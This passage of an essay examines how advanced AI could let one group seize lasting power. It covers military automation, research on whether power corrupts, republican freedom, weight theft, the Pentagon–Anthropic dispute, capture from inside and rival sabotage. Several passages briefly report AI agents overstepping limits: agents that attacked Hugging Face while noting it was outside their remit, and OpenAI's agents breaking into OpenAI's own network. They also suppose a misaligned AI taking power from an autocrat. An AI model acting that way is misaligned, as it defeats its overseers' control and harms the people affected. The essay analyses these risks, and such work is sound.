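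An autocracy would start with fewer courts, newspapers and opposition parties able to resist its ruler. Former White House adviser Ben Buchanan warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that AI could greatly strengthen surveillance, censorship and crackdowns in autocracies. He also thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI. An autocrat who replaced disloyal generals with misaligned AI could lose power to the AI instead.

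### Would governments, armies or the AI itself prevent it?

Governments have strong reasons to restrain an AI company that grows too powerful, but they can act only on what they know. Forethought noted in its April 2025 report that no rule then required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

A more recent agreement did little to change this. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises the accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed that September, because it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Intelligence agencies may know much more than the accord entitles them to. But a government that depended on a company's AI, as Cotra fears, might hesitate to act. Monitoring companies also would not stop a head of government from misusing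 AI that the state already controls.

Armies offer another protection, because they are usually cautious about new weapons that might fail or fall into the wrong hands. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for ensuring its actions are legal. If armies took decades to replace soldiers with machines, a would-be ruler would still need soldiers during that time. Forethought replies that competition could force armies to hurry, especially if AI researchers were inventing new weapons quickly and a rival was adopting them. Commanders worried about losing a war might dismiss the danger of a coup as theoretical.

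Forethought adds that an army would not have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. But Kapp took Berlin with a single brigade and then could not govern it. Similarly, a partly automated army might be enough to seize a capital, but the new ruler would still need civil servants, bankers and engineers until AI could replace them too. Slow automation in any of these areas would therefore keep the ruler dependent on people for longer, and robots are likely to take longer than office software.

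The AI might also refuse a ruler's orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to reject orders to help with a coup. A well-designed system could be a better safeguard than human soldiers because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family, and if one copy refused an order, the others probably would too.

But making that refusal reliable would be difficult. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside what they were supposed to do, and went ahead anyway. A leader could use AI to write a convincing legal justification, or get access to a version without the safeguards. An AI that simply followed the law would obey a ruler who had already changed it, so it would protect better against a sudden coup than against gradual erosion of legal limits. An AI that used its own judgement could resist gradual erosion too, but generals would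 be reluctant to deploy robots that might disobey them in a war, and if the robots' judgement was wrong, the army would have armed a misaligned AI.

Military AI systems copied from one model would also be more likely than human soldiers to all obey an order or all refuse it. When a human army receives an unlawful order, thousands of people decide separately whether to obey, and a coup can fail because some of them refuse. If a single project supplied every military system, its training would largely determine in advance whether the whole army obeyed.

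## Would a well-meaning holder of such power be safe?

The danger of an army that obeys one person seems to depend on who that person is. If thoughtful people who wanted everyone to flourish ran the leading AI project, they could use their unchecked power to cure diseases, end poverty and stop others from building weapons. On this view, a single project is dangerous only if the wrong people run it, so the sensible response is to find suitable people to run it.

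The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt disputes this in *AI centralization and the one ring*. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the One Ring gives its master the power to dominate the world, and several wise characters refuse it because they fear what it would do to them. Cotton-Barratt expects AI could do a tremendous amount of good, and he does not think it is evil as the Ring is. But he is wary of putting so much power in one place, partly for reasons that apply even to people who mean well.

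### How power could change its holder

Cotton-Barratt's explanation starts with ordinary social pressure. Most people want good things for others but also have less admirable desires. Other people reward them for behaving well and punish them for behaving badly. Since people can partly tell what others are really like, pretending to be decent takes effort, and many find it easier to become decent.

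Someone with enough power escapes this pressure, because they no longer gain materially from other people's approval or suffer from their anger. Subordinates may also hide bad news. For example, staff might be too frightened to tell the head of an all-powerful project that a well-intentioned scheme was ruining people's lives. People who do slightly unethical things to keep their power may persuade themselves that those things were right, and then do worse.

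If this is correct, a long record of decency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person built that record while others could push back. Cotton-Barratt compares this to AI alignment. Nobody knows how to build an AI that people could safely trust with the universe, and he thinks nobody knows how to choose such a human either. Society works fairly well because people with roughly similar amounts of power influence and depend on one another.

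This is a hypothesis, and Cotton-Barratt says he formed it partly by questioning language models about prominent theories. He also mentions, on the other side, that someone with absolute power no longer has to do unethical things to get more. An optimist could add that the holder would be so rich that generosity would cost almost nothing, so even mild goodwill might be enough to give everyone a good life. That is plausible for material comfort, but less reassuring for people who disagree with the holder, since wealth does not remove the drawbacks of tolerating them.

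Power might attract bad people even if it didn't corrupt good ones. Cotton-Barratt expects people who want control to be drawn to an organisation that has great power or seems likely to get it. He therefore thinks it may be especially important that nobody in the organisation has too much say over who else holds power. For example, a director who appoints the auditors, the security chief and the board can choose people who won't object to the director's decisions.

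The founders' successors also have to be decent. If each new leader has a 95% chance of being decent and staying that way, the chance that twenty in a row do so is only about 36%.

### Evidence on whether power corrupts

Many powerful people behave badly. Power may have made them worse, or people who were already ruthless may be more likely to seek it. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving power to people at random.

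*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports two experiments with real money. The first had 478 participants. According to IBTimes UK's *High levels of testosterone can lead to corruption, say Swiss researchers*, the researchers randomly assigned 162 business students to be leaders and gave each of them between one and three followers. The leaders decided how much everyone was paid and could take more for themselves, but for every 5 units they gained, their followers lost 6.

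Bendahan and colleagues varied power by changing the number of followers and the range of choices open to the leader. They describe the leader's satisfaction with the formula

U = L + lx − θ(p) · max(x − n, 0)

where L is the money the leader starts with, x is how much the leader takes, l is the gain from each step, and n is the most that people consider acceptable. The term θ(p) is the psychological cost of each step beyond that norm, and it falls as the leader's power, p, rises.

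Suppose each step beyond the norm gains the leader 5 units but feels as bad as losing 7. The leader stops at the norm. If more power reduces the bad feeling to 4, every further step is worth taking to the leader, who then takes as much as the rules allow. In this model, a small change in conscience can change behaviour a lot, though the effect may be less abrupt in real people.

Having more followers and having more choices both made leaders more corrupt. In the second experiment, which had 240 participants and followed leaders over time, participants first said how a responsible leader should behave. Hot Air's *Does testosterone make people greedy?* (2014) reports that about half the leaders with less power kept to the norms they had helped set, but only 19% of those with more power did. Leaders who scored higher on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect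 them from the effect of power.

That last result matters most for the idea of choosing good people. Careful selection would help a great deal if power only revealed what people were already like, but a well-chosen leader could still turn out badly if power also makes honest people less honest. The psychologist Vanessa Bohns, quoted in Hot Air, prefers a different reading, in which power makes people less inhibited rather than corrupt. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that a wider range of choices lets a greedy leader take more without becoming greedier.

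The corruption was worst among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) similarly found that power made people with high testosterone, but not those with low testosterone, feel more entitled to special treatment. They suggest that power and narcissism may reinforce each other. Neither result helps much in predicting which individuals would be safe, and testing leaders' hormones would be a poor safeguard.

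Research on the psychology of power has a mixed replication record. Many older experiments asked people to remember or imagine having power, and Bendahan and colleagues point out that participants may guess what the experimenter expects. They cite an older finding that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view, but in 2016 the Many Labs 3 project repeated an experiment on this at about twenty universities and found almost no effect. The interaction with testosterone deserves particular caution, because researchers generally need many more participants to establish an interaction than a simple difference.

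Evidence from politics is harder to interpret but involves real power. In a 2011 study, the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian towns to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors in their final term. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27% less money. This fits Cotton-Barratt's explanation well, because the final-term mayors held the same office but had less reason to care what voters thought.

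A 2014 study by Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared Indian politicians who won elections with the runners-up. It found that the winners' wealth grew three to five percentage points a year faster, and that the difference came from those who became ministers. Because both groups had sought power, the comparison helps separate the effect of holding office from the traits of people who seek it. But officials can get richer legally, and taking money is a much smaller wrong than tyranny.

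Studies disagree about whether government jobs attract dishonest people. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian students to report dice rolls that determined their pay, and those who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is rare, the more honest students preferred public service. What a job offers seems to affect who wants it, and control of the only superintelligence would offer more than any existing job.

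The evidence makes it reasonable to expect that many people would behave worse if nobody could hold them to account, but it cannot show how many would become tyrants. Nearly a fifth of the more powerful leaders in the experiment kept to the norm, and a student's power over three followers is far smaller than power over the world. Still, anyone who proposes a benevolent holder has to explain how to identify in advance someone who would not behave worse with that power.

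### The kindly master

Suppose the holder is an exception and never harms anyone. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives a reason to object anyway. Pettit is the leading modern philosopher of republicanism, here meaning a theory of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. Romans held that a slave was unfree even if the master, or *dominus*, was kind, because the slave could spend his days as he liked only if the master let him.

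Pettit calls this condition domination. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, so that people are free if nobody blocks their options. Pettit replies that a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of the doors at will. People may walk through all of them for years and still depend on the doorkeeper's mood. He sees the same dependence in an employee whose boss can fire her at any time without a reason, however pleasant the boss is.

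An AI project could leave everybody dependent on its goodwill, even if it provided free medicine, a generous income and excellent advice, and let every newspaper criticise it. If it could withdraw all this whenever it liked and nobody could resist, newspapers would be able to criticise it only for as long as it allowed them to.

Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for whether people are free. They should be able to look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to someone else's power. People who depend on a kindly master have reason to flatter him and avoid annoying him, and may do so even if he would prefer honesty.

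The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two more examples. A slave who learns to read his master's moods may suffer fewer beatings, but it seems odd to say he is becoming freer. If a colony wins independence from an empire that mostly ignored it, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did, its people face more interference, yet most would say they have gained political freedom.

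Critics object that domination is just the risk of interference, so a master who was certain to stay kind would take nothing away from the slave. Republicans answer that the risk can be reduced by improving the master's character or by limiting his power, but only limiting his power gives the slave any standing of his own. Critics also mention parents, who have great power over their children in a relationship that is plainly valuable. The encyclopedia replies that the relationship can be good as a whole even if the arbitrary power in it is not. Children's rights reduced that power and made the relationship better.

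The reply about parents works less well for superintelligence. Some power over children is unavoidable because children can't look after themselves, and a defender of a single project could say that humanity will be in the same position beside superintelligent AI. But children grow up, and their parents usually want them to, while people under a permanent guardian could not expect to become independent.

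### Being harmed and being at someone's mercy

Objecting to domination is different from predicting that the holder will do harm. Someone might think there is a 95% chance that a project would treat people well forever. The prediction of harm concerns the other 5%. Pettit's argument implies that something would be wrong even if the project did treat people well, because their good treatment would depend on the project's continuing to choose it.

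Cotton-Barratt also thinks that overtaking the world would be wrong roughly regardless of what followed, because it would deprive every other country, organisation and person of power without asking them. He contrasts it with persuading people to share one's values, or earning money by selling them things they want. How a project gets power is separate from how it uses it, since a project could take power illegitimately and then give it back, or get it through a fair vote and then dominate everyone.

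These moral claims do not depend on uncertain psychology, but it is hard to know how much weight they deserve. The encyclopedia describes republican freedom as one good among others. A person who valued it highly might still accept a period under a kindly master if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction. Someone who thinks political power matters only as protection against mistreatment would not object to domination if that protection were certain. Because it never is, people who hold either view would often favor the same precautions.

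Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence that nobody controls. Many researchers hope to make such an AI friendly, but Sparrow argues that success would leave people in the position of well-treated pets. One reply is that a friendly AI would act only in people's interests. Sparrow answers that its power would be compatible with freedom only if people could contest its decisions and stop it when it failed to convince them, and the AI would be too strong for them to do so.

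Another reply is that an AI might be designed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits, but he thinks the AI would still dominate people if it could harm them should it ever want to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for the AI to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way. Permanently fixing an AI's goals would also lock in any mistake its designers had made.

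Sparrow's argument counts against building any superintelligence, whether one or several. People who faced three all-powerful AI projects could be at the mercy of all three. Having several projects makes people freer only if it gives them some leverage, such as the ability to leave one project for another or use one project's AI to resist the rest. Cotton-Barratt hopes for this when he imagines three Rings in place of one. The projects would compete to sell AI to everyone else, and customers could demand proof that the AI was not secretly loyal to its developer. The projects could also punish one another for bad behavior, which might restore some of the social pressure that keeps people decent.

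### Could a single project limit itself?

Defenders of a single project could propose dividing authority within it, giving it an international mandate, or training its AI to obey the law, rather than relying on one person's good character. Each of these measures is meant to limit the holder's freedom to use that power at will.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed of these designs and is neutral on whether the US government should centralise AI development. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop the project from training new models or expanding what existing ones are allowed to do. The people who measure risks would be separate from those who manage them. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenters could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. The project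 would also plan how to respond to an attempt to seize power from within.

These are serious protections, particularly against a misaligned AI that the leaders don't yet know about, but they are weaker against the leaders themselves. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an alert system modelled on one that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning is very useful to a president who wants to prevent a disaster, but if the president is the problem, staff need to be able to reach someone else with the power to act.

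An international project could include others able to restrain whoever holds such power. Forethought argues that in a coalition of democracies, each member would probably demand checks and balances. The member governments' consent would also partly answer the objection that such power would be illegitimate. Cotton-Barratt agrees that a coalition would be better, but wants citizens as well as governments to approve it. He thinks this would be hard to arrange if AI were already advancing very fast.

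People also need to be able to withdraw their consent after they give it. In an example from Pettit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her the key tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can get the key back tomorrow. If Bob could keep the key forever, her original consent would do little to protect her. An international project would need a similar way for its members to take back the power they had handed over, and the members would need enough power to enforce it.

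Lawful AI might help enforce the board's authority, since leaders whose AI refused illegal orders could not easily ignore the board. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends safeguards of this kind for military AI. But leaders who could retrain the AI could remove these safeguards, so only people the leaders could not dismiss would have to be able to change it.

### Internal rules and outside rivals

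Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, accept that a single project could have checks and balances, and that it could spread the benefits more widely by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But they object that these arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company with rivals has to offer good products and reassurance to keep its customers, while a project without rivals could promise the same things and later change its mind. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan nearly robust enough.

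This objection is strong but can be overstated. Constitutions are also only rules, yet some have restrained powerful governments for centuries because judges, officials, soldiers and voters can refuse to cooperate with someone who breaks them. If AI had replaced everyone who might enforce a board's veto, the veto would do little to restrain whoever controlled the AI.

Outside rivals are not a permanent safeguard either. Cotton-Barratt worries that a few projects might collude until they behaved like one, for example by agreeing to keep their best AI from the public or to stay silent about one another's abuses. A leading project could buy its competitors, and a government strong enough to create a single project could merge several existing ones by decree. Rivals may also fall too far behind to restrain anybody, as in the earlier calculation of a fast research lead.

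Even so, Hadshar and Davidson are probably right that rivals are harder to get rid of than internal rules. A project's leaders can drop a rule on their own, perhaps secretly. To collude, they need the agreement of rivals who could profit by refusing or by exposing them, and outsiders would usually notice a merger. The difference is smallest when there are only two or three rivals, who can agree fairly easily.

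The danger would shrink further if breaking the single project's rules also required outside help. For example, member countries could each host some of its data centres and cut off their electricity if the leaders overruled the board. This would work only while the project needed those data centres, so a well-meaning leader who wanted the limits to last would have to avoid building replacements.

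## Is a single project better protected, or a bigger prize?

Limits on a project's leaders are of little use if somebody else ends up in charge. Even if a country carefully chose who ran its only AI project, a foreign spy could copy the AI, the government could take over the project, or a faction could gain control from inside. Supporters of a merger reply that one project is easier to guard than several. But a single project would also attract more people who wanted to take it or destroy it.

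### Stealing the weights

Forethought finds reasons to expect both better protection and worse threats. Three companies have three sets of security systems, and a mistake in any one of them could let a thief in. A merged project would have one set, more money to spend on it than any of the three had, and probably help from government security agencies. Other weak points, such as buildings to guard and employees a spy could bribe, increase with total size, so a merged project that grew much larger than the three companies combined could have more of them. A merged project might also face more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready.

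The strength of the attacker matters a great deal in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
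| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading cyber power on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top cyber power on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same state could attack at level 4 or level 5, depending on how badly it wanted the weights. It might treat three similar companies as ordinary targets, but it would surely give priority to a project that could one day dominate it. A merger could then raise the defences from level 3 to level 4 but also raise the attack from level 4 to level 5.

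Developers publish too little about their defences for outsiders to know their exact security level. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted it, which is roughly level 3. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own network days after they had attacked Hugging Face. Breaking into a network is not the same as stealing the weights, but a company that struggles to notice its own agents would probably struggle against a top-priority operation by a major power. A reasonable guess is that the leading developers are still around level 3, and RAND thought that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

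Military secrecy can fail too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a single project under army control, with about 125,000 workers at its peak. Two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. An AI thief would have an advantage over Fuchs, because stolen weights are a finished product rather than a set of plans. But the weights of a large model are an enormous file, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its computers and watching for anything unusual.

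A single project could be easier to rob than any one of several projects and still make a theft less likely overall. Suppose three projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen. As in the earlier example of misaligned AI, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 27%, so a single project is less likely to suffer a theft as long as its own risk is below that. If the three used the same flawed security software, their breaches would tend to coincide, and the single project's risk would have to be lower, below about 19% if the flaw were as serious as the shared one in that example.

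This calculation counts thefts but leaves out what the thief gains. A thief who steals from the only project gets an AI that nobody except the victim can match, while one who steals from one of three similar projects still has several near equals. If that difference makes the theft twice as harmful, the break-even risk falls from 27% to about 13.5%. If it makes the theft three times as harmful, the break-even risk falls to 9%, and the single project has to be safer than each of the three it replaced.

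Nobody knows the right multiplier, and it might be less than one. A thief without enough chips could make little use of the weights, and the copy would fall behind as the project trained better models, although it could help the thief develop its own. If a rival state stole the only superintelligence, the theft would also end the monopoly. That might reassure someone who mainly fears a single ruler, unless the thief then sold copies to others or started a war.

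Forethought suggests that the US government could provide strong security for several projects, or require it and leave the companies to pay. The companies would have good reason to comply because AI would be so profitable. Forethought also argues that a merged project's better defences would keep out most criminals and weaker states, but China has far more skill and money than they do, and a merger would give it a stronger motive to steal the weights. Merging the projects is therefore more likely to reduce proliferation than to stop China from getting them.

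A thief who copies the weights leaves the project with its own weights, chips and staff, but a government that seizes the project can take all three.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) tried to force Anthropic to change the terms on which it supplied Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened in detail, and most of its account is undisputed.

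American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

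Amodei answered two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier but would not remove the two restrictions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

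The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only when customers used Claude directly in their contracts with the Department. That morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company.

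Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court in the spring and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Her ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

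On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but thought the Department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that they also worried an overly constrained AI might shut down during an operation. The ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

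In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

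Neither side has won outright so far. The Department did not get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic lost military business. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The government never took Anthropic's weights or carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so this tested the company's ability to resist pressure, not seizure. Anthropic could resist because it had other customers and could turn to independent courts. It also helped that the Department didn't badly need Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from". Those alternatives weakened Anthropic's refusal, since the military could try to get what it wanted elsewhere, but they also made the refusal easier for the government to tolerate.

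If Anthropic had been the only developer of advanced AI, blacklisting it would have left the armed forces without any. The company would have had more bargaining power, but the government would have had a much stronger reason to compel it or take it over. The company's legal position might also have been worse. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would probably hesitate even more to interfere if the company were the country's only source of advanced AI.

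A sole developer would also have fewer knowledgeable allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired senior military officers and a group of 149 former judges. The officers and judges could do the same for a single project, but there would be no engineers at rival laboratories to tell a court whether the government's technical claims made sense.

Contracts would not protect the developer for long once the government had a copy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that after delivery, Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic could enforce its contractual restrictions on use only by going to court or declining to supply the next model. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks might work better, but that possibility alarmed the appeals court.

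There is some merit in Hegseth and Trump's argument that an elected president, not a technology executive, should decide how the country fights. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Department. A private veto over the only advanced AI would give its holder a dangerous amount of power, and most people would probably want the government to be able to override it. But a president who wanted the AI in order to stay in office could use the same legal power.

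Having several companies does not remove this danger, because the leading American ones are all subject to the same government, and a president willing to ignore the courts could seize all of them. But seizing three companies would be harder than seizing one, because each could resist, and any of those fights might go badly or rouse the public. He also could not easily seize a company in another country. He would face no such resistance in taking over a state project, because the government would already own it.

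### Capture from inside

An official or a faction might get control of a single project without seizing it from anyone. Somebody has to decide who may use the most powerful models, what to train the next ones to do, and whom to hire and promote. If one office controls these decisions, a person who gets that office by appointment, bribery or blackmail may need nothing more to control the project.

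An office can give its holder great power without looking important. In 1922 the Soviet Communist Party made Joseph Stalin its General Secretary, a post that many of his colleagues regarded as administrative. It gave him great influence over appointments throughout the party, and by the end of the decade people who owed him their positions had helped him defeat his rivals. In an AI project the equivalent might be the head of security, who could give allies access to the best models and exclude critics as security risks. It might also be whoever approves the training data, since that person could let through data that gives the model a hidden loyalty.

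Formal authority does not always bring real control. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board needed the staff, and the staff could work elsewhere. Neither would be true of a single project that had automated most of its work. Whoever held the controlling position there would be harder to remove, whether a founder, an honest regulator or the leader of a faction.

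A merger also brings the project closer to the head of state. Forethought points out that a government has limited attention and that there is only one president, so fewer projects would probably mean closer ties to each. The state and the developer would become less independent of each other, and a faction that controlled the White House might gain control of the project too.

Having several projects makes theft easier, because a thief has to succeed at only one, but it makes seizing unchecked power harder, because a faction has to control enough projects that the rest can't stop it. If a faction has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of three projects and needs at least two, its chance of success is 2.8%, compared with 10% if there is only one project. This advantage shrinks if the same president or investors can influence all three.

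Defenders of a single project can point to ordinary precautions. American nuclear forces require at least two authorised people for certain sensitive actions, and an AI project could require the same before anyone copied a model's weights or changed its goals. Investigators could also vet the holders of a few critical posts much more thoroughly than they could vet the managers of many companies. These measures should work well against a lone traitor, but less well against a faction that had gradually filled several posts or a leader who chose the investigators.

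One person can also control a private company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he is already in charge there without having to capture it. Having rival companies helps, even if all of them are badly governed, because a person who controls one still faces the others.

### Rivals who would rather wreck it

Countries that could neither steal a project nor gain control of it might try to stop it from succeeding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil the training of new models, and eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore think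 an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be dangerous, because China would notice the enormous facilities and act before the project succeeded.

A simple calculation shows why the prospect of dominance matters so much. Let q be the chance that the project succeeds if left alone, L the rival's loss if it does, s the chance that sabotage prevents this, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile to the rival if

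s × q × L > C

Suppose that q is 30%, s is 50% and the rival puts its loss from being dominated at 100. The rival will act against the project if it expects to lose less than 15 by doing so. If the project would only become one of several strong powers, and the rival puts its loss from that outcome at 20, the threshold falls to 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how a project can make itself a target by convincing others that it will win.

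*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, turns this into an argument against racing. People who favour a race usually believe that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true and rival governments understand it, they have a strong reason to attack before the race is over, so racing is likely to cause a war. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. If each side could reliably check what the other is doing, restraint might therefore be possible.

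Forethought expects a milder version of the same reaction. A merger of Western projects might lead China to merge its own, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The merger could also give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful near the end. But a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause while it was winning.

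States have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons programme before it succeeded. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. A country that attacked an American AI project would risk retaliation from a nuclear power, so covert sabotage seems much more likely than bombing.

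Sabotage might also fail. A project could spread its work across many data centres and keep backup copies of its weights, and rivals might not know how close it was to success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the threat of sabotage as partly useful, because it could discourage everyone from seeking dominance. But this works only if governments judge one another's progress accurately. If a government wrongly believed that a rival was weeks from superintelligence, it might start a war over a project that was years away or would never have worked.

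Keeping several companies would not necessarily reassure rival states. China might regard three American laboratories with close ties to the Pentagon as a single threat, and an international project that excluded China might alarm it just as much. Letting China join the project, or at least inspect it, would do more to reduce its reasons for attacking. But this would also let more people see the project's defences up close, and some of them might try to steal the model weights.

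## Could one group's values become permanent?

A project that survived theft, capture and sabotage could leave its leaders in charge of the world. People under past tyrants could at least expect their rule to end eventually. Stalin died, Hitler lost a war, and the Khmer Rouge fell in less than four years. The worry is that a single actor with advanced AI could remove nearly everything that used to end or soften such rule, and that its values could then last as long as civilisation.

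### How past regimes ended

Dictators are mostly overthrown by people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, and foreign intervention 16.

But a regime can outlive its leader. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A leader's death is more likely to change what a regime does than to end it. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin, but it killed far fewer people. Mao's party still rules China, but Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. This kind of softening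 matters as much as collapse to whether one group's values could last.

Economic failure and loss of faith, often together, can also bring down a regime. By the 1980s the Soviet economy had fallen well behind the West's, and some Communist Party leaders doubted that their system could catch up.

### Caplan on outside rivals

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government could one day rule the whole world and last. In a draft passage he posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether earlier totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If by accident, later rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

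Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because the regime keeps its character only if each leader hands power to another believer. A totalitarian state with freer rivals would fall dangerously behind them if it shut out the world, so it has to let some of its future leaders see how other countries live, and some of them lose their faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out doubt much more easily.

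Alexander Yakovlev's career fits this argument well. He spent a year at Columbia University in New York as a Soviet exchange student, later served as ambassador to Canada, and became one of the main thinkers behind Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. But Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland and then kept his family's dictatorship going in North Korea, next door to a far richer South. Contact with the outside can even help a regime. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life under communism, apparently because it entertained them. However, they studied the public rather than future leaders, who are the subject of Caplan's argument.

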